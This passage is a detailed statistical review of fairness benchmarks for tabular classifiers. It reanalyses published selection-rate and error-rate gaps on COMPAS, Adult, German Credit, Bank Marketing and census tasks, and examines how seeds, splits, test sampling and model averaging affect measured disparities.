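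| German Credit, sex | 7.36 ± 4.35 | 4.89 ± 1.77 | 14.45 ± 11.55 | 2.74 ± 1.76 | Biased, large spread |

Han and colleagues marked 19 of the 29 pairs as biased, 3 as biased with a large standard deviation, and 7 as unbiased. The three with a large standard deviation are the Bank Marketing pair and the two German Credit pairs. The seven unbiased pairs all come from larger census datasets. Every image and text pair was marked as biased, and the largest gap, 52.39 ± 1.27 points, was between men and women in a task that predicts whether a celebrity's photograph is labelled attractive.

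These verdicts have no stated numerical rule, but the selection-rate gaps suggest one. The pairs marked unbiased have average gaps of 2.09 points or less, and all the others have at least 3.61, so any cutoff between those values would reproduce the division. The "large spread" mark fits a cutoff on the standard deviation between 3.48 and 4.27 points, but not a cutoff on the standard deviation relative to the gap. The gap by race in the text dataset was 4.56 ± 2.28, which varies more relative to its size than Bank Marketing's gap does, yet it received the plain "biased" mark.

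Han and colleagues changed the heading above their verdicts from "Bias?" in the preprint to "Recommend?" in the published paper. A note there explains that the marks reflect only the researchers' own recommendation and that the right metric depends on the application. The figures for the 27 pairs are the same in both versions.

### Comparing the spread with sampling error

A large standard deviation can mean that the test set is small or that training produces different models. The next table compares the observed spread with the spread that sampling alone should produce. The calculation assumes 20% test sets, uses the observed selection rates, and allows for overlap between test sets. For COMPAS by race, it compares Black defendants with everyone else, because Han and colleagues kept all 6,172 rows. The last column gives the corrected 95% interval for the average gap.

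| Dataset and attribute | Average selection-rate gap | Noise floor | Observed spread | Spread expected from sampling | Interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15.7 to 17.6 |
| Adult, race | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11.3 to 13.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 10.1 to 16.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 12.2 to 21.5 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 to 16.6 |
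| German Credit, age | 12.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | about 7 | 4.1 to 20.3 |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4 to 5 | 1.5 to 13.2 |

With ten runs, each standard deviation is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so small differences between the two spread columns mean little. On Adult, sampling accounts for nearly all of the variation. Both Adult gaps and both COMPAS gaps pass the three checks for a stable disparity. Their averages are between 4.8 and 24 standard deviations above zero, so they are very unlikely to have changed direction in any of the ten runs, and their intervals lie far above the noise floor.

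The German Credit disparity by sex is too small and too imprecisely measured to count as consistent. Chance alone would give an average of 5.3 points with a standard deviation of about 4, and Han and colleagues found an average of 7.4 with a standard deviation of 4.4. The excess of 2.1 points is smaller than the corrected standard error of the mean, 2.6 points. The interval around the mean also includes the 8.4 points expected from a network that copies the difference in the labels. We therefore cannot tell from the ten runs whether the network copies that difference or has no disparity by sex, so "biased, with a large standard deviation" is too strong a description.

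The evidence for an age gap in German Credit is stronger but still incomplete. The average gap is 12.2 points, just under the 12.4 needed to pass the size check, which is twice the noise floor of 6.2. The interval starts at 4.1, below the floor. With a 30% test set, the floor would be lower and the gap would pass the size check, but the interval would widen and still include the floor.

The ratio of selection rates by age averaged 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of runs would fall below the four-fifths threshold, so a researcher with only one run could conclude either that the model passes or that it fails. On Adult by sex, the ratio was 32.5 ± 2.6%, so every run would fail.

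Bank Marketing's average gap is seven times the noise floor, and its interval starts at 5.2 points, so a disparity by age exists. But the spread between runs is nearly twice what sampling predicts, so sampling explains only about a third of the variance. Most of the rest must come from differences between the trained networks. Runs one standard deviation below and above the average would give gaps of 6.6 and 15.2 points, so a bias-reduction method that appeared to halve the gap in one run might have had no effect.

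### Steady scores, unsteady decisions

In Bank Marketing, the area between the two age groups' score distributions averaged 10.64 points, almost the same as the selection-rate gap, but its standard deviation was 1.63, compared with 4.27 for the gap. For age in German Credit, the standard deviations were 1.63 and 6.02. The difference in scores between age groups was about the same in each run, while the difference in yes-or-no predictions varied more. The 0.5 cut-off causes this, though in different ways in the two datasets.

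Bank Marketing networks ranked clients almost equally well in every run. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen subscriber scores higher than a randomly chosen non-subscriber, was 94.05 ± 0.19%. Accuracy was also steady at 91.17 ± 0.57%, but the F1 score varied much more, at 54.31 ± 11.14%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 also depends on how many of them exceed 0.5. At the average accuracy, a network with an F1 score one standard deviation below the mean would predict a subscription for about 4% of clients, compared with about 14% for a network one standard deviation above the mean.

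When only about one client in nine subscribes, many likely subscribers have scores fairly close to 0.5. A small upward shift in all the scores leaves the clients' ranking unchanged but adds many positive predictions in both groups, and more in the group with higher scores. Suppose the older clients' selection rate is always 44% of the younger clients' rate, close to the average ratio that Han and colleagues report. If the network selects 6% of older clients, it selects 13.6% of younger ones, and the gap is 7.6 points. If it selects 10% of older clients, it selects 22.7% of younger ones, and the gap is 12.7 points. The measured ratio was steadier than the measured gap, with a standard deviation equal to 13% of its average, compared with 39% for the gap.

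In German Credit, the share predicted positive was fairly steady, but the selection-rate gap is unstable because each test set has only about 38 young borrowers. If one of their scores rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the group's approval rate moves by 2.6 points, while the area between the score distributions changes by at most 0.05 points. A few borderline borrowers can therefore change the gap substantially while the scores stay almost the same.

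Like an absolute gap, the area between distributions will be above zero by chance even when the groups are identical. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would give German Credit by sex an average area of 4.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The observed area was almost the same, at 4.89 ± 1.77, so using scores instead of decisions does not support the claim of a disparity by sex either.

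For German Credit by age, the observed 10.01 points is well above the 5.6 or so that chance would give, which suggests that young borrowers receive different scores. But the standard deviation of 1.63 is surprisingly small. With 38 young borrowers, a real difference in average scores should vary by about 4 or 5 points between splits, so the ten runs probably make the gap look more precise than it is. Bank Marketing does not have this problem. Its area is 10.64 points, and with its group sizes chance would give at most 2.8, however the scores are distributed.

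On COMPAS, the cut-off affects the size of the disparity more than its stability. The area between the score distributions of Black and non-Black defendants was 8.15 points, less than half the selection-rate gap of 16.83, because many scores lie near 0.5. The area is the appropriate measure of whether the model scores the groups differently, but assessing the resulting decisions requires the selection-rate gap at the cut-off that will be used.

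### Gaps in error rates

The equalized-odds gap appears to be the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For Adult by sex, the accuracy, F1 score and other gaps that Han and colleagues report imply a false positive rate gap of about 6.1 points. Adding the equal-opportunity gap of 7.9, which is the gap in true positive rates, gives 14.0, close to the reported 14.16. Taking the larger of the two gaps would give about 8, and their average would be 7.

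German Credit's equalized-odds gaps are at or below the level expected by chance. The gap by sex is 14.45 points, against a chance level of about 16, and the gap by age is 17.97, against about 18. Both are slightly larger than Adult's gap by sex, which is 14.16 points. German Credit's equal-opportunity gap by sex, 2.74 points, is also below its chance level of 5.2. These runs provide no evidence that the network made different errors for male and female borrowers.

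In Bank Marketing, the disparity lies mainly in false positives. If the age group is people under 25, a test set has only about 48 subscribers in that group, so the noise floor for equal opportunity is about 5.9 points, close to the observed gap of 6.16. Subtracting the equal-opportunity gap from the equalized-odds gap leaves an average false positive rate gap of about 4.6 points, about four times its noise floor of 1.1. The ten runs therefore support the claim that the model wrongly predicts subscriptions more often for one age group, but not that it misses actual subscribers unequally.

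Both metrics show stable gaps on Adult and COMPAS, but these gaps exceed their floors by smaller margins than the selection-rate gaps do. For Adult by sex, the interval for the equal-opportunity gap is 4.1 to 11.8 points, above the floor of 2.3. For COMPAS by race, it is about 15 to 25 points, above a floor of 3.8. For COMPAS by sex, the interval starts at 5.2 points, only slightly above the floor, which is between 4 and 5 depending on how many women in the test set have a new arrest.

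### Larger census datasets

Han and colleagues tested six prediction tasks from larger census datasets that researchers have proposed as replacements for Adult. One of the tasks uses KDD Census, an older income dataset with 292,550 rows. The other five use between 80,329 and 378,817 rows from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US household survey. These tasks involve predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, has moved recently, or has a long commute. Noise floors again assume a 20% test set.

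| Task and attribute | Selection-rate gap | Noise floor | Area between score distributions | Equalized-odds gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Census, sex | 3.61 ± 1.60 | 0.1 | 5.20 ± 0.35 | 14.97 ± 7.11 | 0.77 ± 0.37 | Biased |
| KDD Census, race | 1.35 ± 1.17 | 0.1 | 3.31 ± 0.15 | 6.56 ± 5.83 | 0.28 ± 0.25 | Unbiased |
| ACS income, sex | 9.10 ± 0.31 | 0.4 | 8.27 ± 0.24 | 3.38 ± 0.61 | 1.75 ± 0.41 | Biased |
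| ACS income, race | 9.81 ± 0.39 | 0.4 | 7.71 ± 0.29 | 9.72 ± 0.73 | 6.21 ± 0.48 | Biased |
| ACS employment, sex | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.56 ± 0.12 | 10.77 ± 0.20 | 0.90 ± 0.18 | Unbiased |
| ACS employment, race | 1.42 ± 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.99 ± 0.11 | 3.48 ± 0.82 | 2.19 ± 0.45 | Unbiased |
| ACS public insurance, sex | 2.09 ± 0.64 | 0.4 | 2.35 ± 0.16 | 2.30 ± 1.32 | 1.52 ± 1.00 | Unbiased |
| ACS public insurance, race | 0.48 ± 0.32 | 0.4 | 1.98 ± 0.20 | 4.63 ± 0.38 | 4.03 ± 0.72 | Unbiased |
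| ACS moving home, sex | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.51 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | Unbiased |
| ACS moving home, race | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.2 | 1.15 ± 0.17 | 0.82 ± 1.13 | 0.18 ± 0.29 | Unbiased |
| ACS commuting, sex | 8.60 ± 0.45 | 0.4 | 5.02 ± 0.28 | 12.90 ± 0.82 | 5.72 ± 0.44 | Biased |
| ACS commuting, race | 9.62 ± 0.67 | 0.4 | 6.07 ± 0.22 | 15.19 ± 1.24 | 6.50 ± 0.99 | Biased |

"Unbiased" here means that the selection-rate gap is too small to be useful for testing methods, though a gap may still exist. The gaps for employment by race and public insurance by sex are only 1.42 and 2.09 points, but both pass the size and precision checks because the test sets are large. The gaps for moving home are no larger than expected by chance.

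The verdicts also leave out disparities that show up on other metrics. Han and colleagues marked employment by sex as unbiased, but its equalized-odds gap is 10.77 ± 0.20 points, one of the steadiest results in the benchmark. Since the equal-opportunity gap is only 0.90 points, nearly all of it must come from a gap of about 10 points in false positive rates. Selection rates can still be almost equal, because a group in which fewer people have jobs can have more false positives. This task would be a poor test for methods that aim at demographic parity but a good one for those that aim at equal error rates.

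KDD Census by race shows the same pattern as Bank Marketing. The area between score distributions was 3.31 ± 0.15 points, while the selection-rate gap was 1.35 ± 1.17. About 94% of people in the file have the same label, and the network predicted that label for about 98%. Because so few people are on the other side of the cut-off, small shifts in the scores change the gap by a large proportion.

### Later repetitions

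Later work with other kinds of model supports the results for Adult and COMPAS. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees) before applying a correction. Judging by the widths of their confidence intervals, each result comes from about 100 runs. They report average odds, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The table shows the absolute value of each gap and, for comparison, half of Han and colleagues' equalized-odds gap.

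| Baseline model | Adult by sex, selection rate | Adult by sex, average odds | COMPAS by race, average odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7 ± 0.7 | 9.6 ± 1.4 | 20.3 ± 4.3 |
| Random forest | 19.3 ± 0.8 | 8.5 ± 1.6 | 14.9 ± 5.9 |
| XGBoost | 18.5 ± 0.8 | 7.3 ± 1.5 | 15.0 ± 5.5 |
| Neural network (Han and colleagues) | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.1 ± 1.6 | 14.5 ± 3.3 |

Arévalo and Oliva's three models gave results within a few points of those from Han and colleagues' neural network. Part of the difference on Adult may arise because the three models use the protected attribute as an input and the network does not.

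Arévalo and Oliva define their metrics as absolute differences, but every baseline figure in their tables for these gaps is negative, so the results must be signed, which makes them better evidence about direction. The least steady gap, for the random forest on COMPAS, averages 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so it would reverse in roughly one run in 200. Arévalo and Oliva treat the runs as independent, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. For logistic regression on COMPAS, correcting for overlapping data widens the published interval from 19.5 to 21.2 points to about 16 to 25 with a 20% test set, which is still far from zero.

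*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is more open about this dependence. It repeats the split with ten seeds on Adult, COMPAS and the ACS income task, and states that its intervals are conditional on the dataset because each seed divides the same rows again. It also reports a base rate gap of 8.6 points between white and non-white people in the 2018 California data for the ACS task. Han and colleagues' network had a selection-rate gap by race of 9.8 on ACS income, so its predictions differed by race about as much as such labels do.

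Small test sets are also a problem outside German Credit. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), the variation between training seeds was small compared with the differences between methods on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets. But on Communities and Crime, which has 400 test rows, the variation between seeds in two fairness metrics was about as large as the effect of the methods. A 20% test split of German Credit has only 200 rows.

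Simson and colleagues repeated baseline training on a much wider range of data, using logistic regression with five seeds and splits for each of 136 combinations of dataset and attributes, including Bank Marketing by age. They analyzed how far fairness methods move each metric from the baseline, but not whether the baseline gap is stable, so their study does not settle the question for Bank Marketing.

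In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran Han and colleagues' code and also varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture. They object that the original benchmark used one setting for each dataset. The same objection applies to the baseline gaps, because ten runs with one set of training choices cannot show how much the gaps depend on those choices.

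They also measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about individuals. Among baseline models, the share of people whose prediction changed between at least two models was 15% on Bank Marketing, 17% on Adult, 55% on German Credit and 93% on COMPAS. On COMPAS, almost any defendant's prediction can depend on which of several similarly accurate models is trained, yet Black defendants as a group are consistently predicted positive more often across runs. On Bank Marketing, by contrast, predictions for most clients are fairly consistent, but the gap between age groups varies from run to run because the smaller group is only 2.6% of the file and few clients of any age receive a positive prediction.

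## Averaging over thousands of models: does the disparity disappear?

With only ten runs, a gap could come from the few models researchers happened to train. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2024), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained thousands of models on each of several datasets, and about a million on German Credit. They concluded that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for variation between models, even without a bias-reduction method. If this is right, the racial gaps in error rates that Han and colleagues measured on COMPAS are mostly due to which models they happened to train.

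The paper's tables do not support that conclusion for COMPAS. The figures labelled as false positive and false negative rates appear to be shares of everyone in a group, which can look equal even when the true rates differ. When these figures are converted to the usual rates, they show clear gaps between white and non-white defendants. There is much better evidence for the findings that many individual predictions are arbitrary and that German Credit is too small to give reliable error rates by sex.

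### How the experiment works

Cooper and colleagues set aside 20% to 30% of each dataset for testing. From the rest, they drew 101 bootstrap training sets, sampling with replacement, and trained one model on each. All 101 models made predictions for the same test set. They repeated this with ten splits, which gave 1,010 models for each dataset and type of model, except for the largest datasets, where they used five splits.

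The main types of model were logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. Cooper and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and avoided training methods that process examples in random order, so that the models would differ mainly because of their training data. They withheld the protected attribute from the models and used a cut-off of 0.5.

The study divided the 6,167 COMPAS rows into white and non-white defendants and the 30,162 Adult rows by sex. For German Credit, it used a corrected version and dropped 310 rows whose code does not separate single men from some women, which left 690. It also tested a Taiwanese credit dataset, three American Community Survey tasks for California, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. It did not include Bank Marketing, so it provides no evidence about that dataset's age gap.

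To measure how far the models agree about one person, Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two different models, chosen at random, make the same prediction. If B₀ of the B models predict negative and B₁ predict positive,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Suppose 71 of 101 models predict that a defendant will be arrested again and 30 predict that he will not. The fraction of model pairs that disagree is 2 × 30 × 71 / (101 × 100), or 0.42, so self-consistency is 0.58. A unanimous prediction scores 1. A vote of 51 to 50 scores 0.495, slightly below a half because the formula never pairs a model with itself. The calculation does not use the recorded label, so 101 models that all make the same mistake are perfectly self-consistent.

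They also combined the models' predictions. An ordinary majority vote would accept a result of 51 to 50, although retraining could easily reverse it. Their procedure therefore makes a prediction only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree, and otherwise abstains. A second version replaces each of the 101 models with a majority vote of many models (51 for COMPAS, Adult and German Credit). These votes agree more often than single models do, so this version abstains less.

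### The published results

For logistic regression on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report average gaps of 2.1 points in false positive rates and 2.4 points in false negative rates. The corresponding gaps were 3.0 and 4.0 points for voting with abstention, and 1.8 and 2.8 points for two-stage voting. These gaps are far below those in most earlier work, and Cooper and colleagues at first thought their results must be wrong.

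Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated the COMPAS experiment with 1,001 logistic regressions on each of 100 splits, or 100,100 models in total. The averages hardly changed. The reported false positive rates were 14.8% for non-white defendants and 12.5% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 18.5% and 20.7%, respectively. Individual models had larger gaps, some in each direction, and they concluded that averaging the unfair models gave an essentially fair result.

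Adult was one of two exceptions. Random forests trained on it had a reported gap of 6.3 points in false negative rates between women and men, and their predictions were less consistent for men. The other was predicting employment in the California survey data, again comparing women and men. Cooper and colleagues describe these as two of the only tasks with any gap above 3 points, although their tables also contain a gap of 4.9 points between women and men for predicting income.

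They argue from these results that earlier studies may have mistaken variance for bias. A researcher who trains a handful of models and picks one could find a large gap, apply a correction and report an improvement, even though averaging more models would have shown little to correct.

### Shares of a group and error rates

In their main text, Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate as a share of the people with negative labels and the false negative rate as a share of the people with positive labels. These are the usual definitions, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which analyzes how error rates in COMPAS depend on how often each group reoffends, uses them too. Under these definitions, a group's total error is a weighted average of the two rates, so it must lie between them.

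The published figures break this rule. For non-white defendants in the large COMPAS experiment, total error was 33.3%, which is far above both 14.8% and 18.5% but equal to their sum. For white defendants, 12.5% and 20.7% add up to the total of 33.2%. For women in Adult with logistic regression, 2.3% and 5.5% add up to the total of 7.8%. The same holds throughout the paper's tables, apart from rounding.

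The likely explanation is that the false positives were counted correctly but divided by the whole group, instead of only those with no new arrest. The 14.8% would then be the share of all non-white defendants who were false positives. An appendix fits this reading, because it describes total error as the sum of false positives and false negatives.

Converting the shares into rates requires each group's base rate, which follows from the same tables. The share predicted positive consists of true positives and false positives, while the base rate consists of true positives and false negatives. Therefore,

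base rate = share predicted positive − false positives + false negatives.

For the logistic regressions on ten splits of COMPAS, this gives 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9% for non-white defendants and 30.8 − 12.6 + 20.7 = 38.9% for white defendants. The decision trees and random forests give the same values to within 0.1 points, as expected if the figures are shares. The result for white defendants is close to the known base rate of 39.1%. The two groups combined give about 45.5%, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports 45.1% for ProPublica's file.

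The last two columns below show false positives divided by the share with negative labels, and false negatives divided by the share with positive labels. These rates do not appear in the paper. All models in the table are logistic regressions, with 100 splits for COMPAS and ten for Adult.

| Group | False positives, % of group | False negatives, % of group | Total error, % | Base rate, % | False positive rate, % | False negative rate, % |
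|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 14.8 | 18.5 | 33.3 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| COMPAS, white | 12.5 | 20.7 | 33.2 | 38.9 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| Adult, women | 2.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 48.2 |
| Adult, men | 7.0 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 31.7 | 10.2 | 38.5 |

The COMPAS gaps become 8.5 points in false positive rates and 15.4 points in false negative rates. Non-white defendants with no new arrest were more often predicted to have one, and white defendants who were arrested again were more often predicted not to be.

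The shares don't show this because the groups have different proportions of people who could be misclassified in each way. About 51 of every 100 non-white defendants have no new arrest, so a false positive rate of 29% produces about 15 false positives. About 61 of every 100 white defendants have no new arrest, so a rate of 20.5% produces 12.5. The higher proportion of white defendants with no new arrest offsets most of the difference in rates.

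Both COMPAS gaps are too large and steady to be sampling error. If the two groups' results vary independently between splits, the gaps have standard deviations of about 3 and 5 points. Correcting for overlapping data then gives 95% intervals of about 4.5 to 12.5 points for false positive rates and 9 to 22 for false negative rates, even if 30% of the rows were in the test set. The noise floors are only about 3 and 4 points. The gap in false negative rates is somewhat smaller than the 20 points Han and colleagues reported, but they compared different groups and trained a different kind of model.

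On Adult, the conversion reverses the direction of the gap. Among people who earn over $50,000, the logistic regressions missed about 48% of women and 38% of men. The published figures show a higher rate for men, with 12.2% of all men and 5.5% of all women being false negatives, because men are far more likely to earn over $50,000. Adult is therefore still an exception to the claim of near-fairness, but women are the disadvantaged group, which fits their lower selection rate in other experiments.

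### Checks on other datasets

The survey task of predicting income by race provides an independent check on the conversion. Its base rates come out at 35.7% for non-white people and 44.3% for white people. The difference of 8.6 points equals the one that *The Pokémon Theorem* reports for the California data. The published logistic regression gaps are 0.0 points in false negatives and 0.6 in false positives. After conversion they are 6.3 and 3.5, and Han and colleagues' results for their neural network imply almost the same gaps, 6.2 and 3.5. The close agreement is partly luck, since the random forests give 4.2 and 3.5, but none of the converted results is near zero.

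Cooper and colleagues also used mortgage data to test whether near-fairness was only a feature of small datasets. The file for New York applicants by race has 244,107 rows, and a positive label means that the lender approved the loan. The logistic regressions produced false positives for almost equal shares of each group, 11.3% of all non-white applicants and 11.5% of all white applicants. But lenders had rejected about 30% of non-white and 21% of white applicants. Among those rejected applicants, the models predicted approval for about 38% of non-white and 54% of white applicants (the false positive rates). The random forests had a smaller gap of about 6 points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the type of model.

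Some of the near-equality remains after the conversion, which does not affect total error on COMPAS (33.3% for non-white and 33.2% for white defendants). Error rates for women and men are also similar in the Taiwanese credit data, where logistic regressions missed about 77% of defaults among women and 76% among men, with false positive rates of about 2% and 3%.

### Selection rates and the effect of voting

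Selection rates, which need no conversion, still show a disparity on COMPAS. On average, the single logistic regressions predicted a new arrest for 45.3% of non-white and 30.8% of white defendants, a gap of 14.5 points. The appendix gives the gap's standard deviation as 0.3, which is much too small because it is the difference between the two groups' standard deviations, 1.5 and 1.2. If the groups vary independently, the gap's standard deviation is √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.9 points. The main text uses this formula for other gaps.

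With the larger figure, the corrected interval for the average gap is still about 11 to 18 points, and the noise floor is about 2.4. Han and colleagues' 16.8-point gap between Black defendants and everyone else lies inside that interval. Selection rates can differ widely between the two groups even when total error is equal, because the models can make different kinds of mistakes in each group.

On COMPAS, voting increased the gap, although it should reduce a gap caused by random differences between models. The next table shows the gaps in percentage points between non-white and white defendants, with error rates converted as before. "Single" means the average over single models. The voting results cover only the defendants for whom the procedure made a prediction.

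| Model and method | Abstained, non-white / white | Selection-rate gap | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | none | 14.5 | 8.1 | 15.8 |
| Logistic regression, voting | 23% / 22% | 18.7 | 8.9 | 21.4 |
| Logistic regression, two-stage | 4% / 4% | 15.6 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Decision tree, single | none | 10.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Decision tree, voting | 62% / 64% | 22.9 | 10.3 | 23.8 |
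| Decision tree, two-stage | 12% / 15% | 15.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Random forest, single | none | 13.0 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Random forest, voting | 54% / 54% | 24.3 | 9.7 | 26.8 |
| Random forest, two-stage | 11% / 11% | 18.6 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

Every gap grew except the one in false positive rate for logistic regression with two-stage voting, which fell by less than a point. Decision trees had the smallest gaps as single models, probably because they are the noisiest. Reversing many predictions at random moves both groups' selection rates towards 50%, which brings them closer together. Voting removes much of this noise and leaves the differences that most trees share.

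Abstention also removes the borderline cases. With random forests, about 21% of all non-white defendants received a confident prediction of a new arrest, compared with 10% of white defendants. About 25% of non-white and 37% of white defendants received a confident prediction of no new arrest. The remaining 54% of each group would need another form of decision. Those decisions would determine whether the complete system had a smaller disparity, and the experiment did not test them.

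Cooper and colleagues report that voting with random forests improved fairness on Adult, because the gap in false negatives between men and women fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points. Converted to shares of high earners, the single forests missed 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. After voting, the forests missed about 46% of the women and 29% of the men among those who received a prediction. Only the men's rate improved, so the gap grew from about 10 to 17 points. The selection-rate gap shrank from 20.0 to 17.1 points, partly because the procedure abstained for 28% of men and only 11% of women.

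On Adult, abstaining cut total error from 17% with single forests to 8% among the people who still received a prediction. Error among the rest was close to 40%, so the procedure does identify people whom the models predict badly. But it does not make the remaining predictions equally accurate for women and men.

### Arbitrary predictions and unusual models

The evidence that individual predictions can be arbitrary does not depend on the disputed error rates. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of 101 models disagreed with the majority for each of them. For nearly a quarter of defendants, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the models were split almost evenly and the prediction depended largely on the choice of bootstrap sample.

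The type of model affects this a good deal. Self-consistency on COMPAS averaged 0.883 for logistic regression, so two models disagreed on about 12% of defendants. Random forests were much more accurate on their training data (mid-90s, versus low 70s for logistic regression) but less accurate on the test data. They had evidently learned details of each bootstrap sample that did not help with new defendants.

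White and non-white COMPAS defendants had almost the same distribution of self-consistency. A disparity can therefore exist even if predictions are equally arbitrary in both groups. On Adult, predictions were less consistent for men, at least with decision trees and random forests. One likely reason is that more men have scores near the cut-off, since the models rate most women as unlikely to have a high income. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, relates this kind of inconsistency to legal rules against arbitrary decisions, which can apply even when groups have equal error rates.

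The size of the disparity also varies widely between single models, although its direction varies less than the published figures suggest. Cooper and colleagues list the most extreme of the 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS. In one, false positives made up 20.1% of all non-white defendants and 10.1% of all white defendants. Assuming average base rates, the false positive rates would be about 39% and 17%, a gap of 23 points before rounding.

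At the other extreme, false positives made up 17.4% of non-white and 21.2% of white defendants, which Cooper and colleagues count as unfairness towards white defendants. Converted to false positive rates, these shares become almost equal, at 34.1% and 34.7%. In the largest apparent reversal in false negatives, shares of 22.9% for non-white and 18.4% for white defendants likewise become rates of about 47% for both. These conversions are approximate because base rates vary by a point or two between test sets, and other forests could have slightly larger reversals. But the extremes range from almost no gap to a large gap in one direction, rather than between large gaps in opposite directions.

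A researcher who trained only one forest could therefore find almost no difference in false positive rates by race or a difference of more than 20 points, which is a good reason to train many models. But averaging can cancel a disparity only if the gaps are in opposite directions, and on COMPAS they are mostly in the same direction.

### A million models on 690 rows

Ten splits gave unstable results for German Credit, so Cooper and colleagues trained 1,001 random forests on each of 1,000 splits. Total error averaged 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 2.3 points. The share of women who were false positives varied even more, averaging 18.3% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Cooper and colleagues describe the groups as statistically equal but warn that the dataset is too small to generalize from reliably.

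The evidence supports the warning better than the claim of equality. Training more models does not add people to the dataset. With a 20% test set, the standard error of the difference in total error is at least 3.4 points after correcting for overlapping splits. The interval around the 0.9-point difference therefore extends nearly 7 points in each direction, so the true difference could be negligible or large enough to matter.

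Most of this uncertainty comes from the women, who made up very roughly one in seven of the 690 rows, judging by how the group figures combine into the totals. Even the share of women with good credit varied in the ten-split experiments. It works out to about 80% of the women in the test sets from the random forest tables but 73% from the decision tree tables, most likely because the splits put different women in the test sets. For men, the share works out to about 73% from both sets of tables.

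The selection-rate gap by sex also changed with the type of model. The share of women predicted to be good risks was higher than the share of men by 8.8 percentage points with logistic regression, 3.9 with random forests and 0.3 with decision trees. For logistic regression, the standard deviation of the gap is about 5.7 points if the two groups' rates vary independently. The corrected interval for that gap is about 1 to 16 points with a 20% test set, and it includes zero with a 30% test set.

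None of this confirms or refutes Han and colleagues' result for German Credit by sex. The 310 rows that Cooper and colleagues dropped appear to be the 310 borrowers whom other papers count as women, so the two studies compared different people.

### Do ensembles reduce disparities?

Research on deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several neural networks, has also produced conflicting conclusions about fairness. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that the groups with the worst results benefit most even from a simple ensemble, in which all networks have the same architecture, training data and settings. Average performance levelled off after four or five networks, but performance for these groups kept rising with up to 50. The method does not require knowing which group a person belongs to.

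*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that ensembles can benefit one group more than another and so widen gaps in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Accuracy still improved for both groups. This is an improvement under minimax fairness, which measures fairness by a model's performance for the worst-served group instead of the difference between groups.

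The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for one group and 80% for another. An ensemble that raises these figures to 74% and 82% narrows the gap from 10 to 8 points. One that raises them to 72% and 85% widens it to 13, although both groups are better off. The effect on the gap depends on which group has more errors that vary from model to model, because combining models can correct those errors but not the ones that nearly all the models make.

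The COMPAS forests fit the second pattern. With two-stage voting, the converted false positive rate fell from 35% to 30% for non-white defendants and from 26% to 17% for white defendants, so both groups had fewer false positives but the gap widened. The corresponding false negative rate fell from 39% to 34% for non-white defendants and stayed at 51% for white defendants. Part of the change comes from abstaining on 11% of cases. Cooper and colleagues note that voting can raise accuracy for both groups while widening the gap between them.

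## Experiments that separate the effects of seed, split and test sample

Han and colleagues changed the split and the training seed together, so we can't tell from their ten runs which one changed the disparity. Other researchers have varied one source of randomness while holding the rest fixed. Their results suggest that on German Credit and COMPAS, most of the variation comes from which people are in the test set. For age groups in Bank Marketing, most of it comes from differences between the trained networks. On Adult, neither source changes the gap between men and women much unless researchers also tune the cut-off.

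### Resampling the test set of a fixed model

Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, isolated the effect of the test sample by never retraining their models. They trained logistic regressions on 5,000 rows of COMPAS, leaving 1,150 for testing, and on 600 rows of South German Credit, a corrected version of German Credit, leaving 400. From these test rows they drew 800 bootstrap test sets of the same size, and measured each model's accuracy and equal-opportunity gap on every one. The gap was between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and between borrowers aged 25 or under and older borrowers in the credit data.

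The table shows results for their baseline models without regularization (a penalty on large weights). All figures are in percentage points. The standard deviations after the ± signs are the square roots of the published variances.

| Dataset | Protected attribute as an input | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | No | 62.2 ± 1.5 | 21.7 ± 4.5 |
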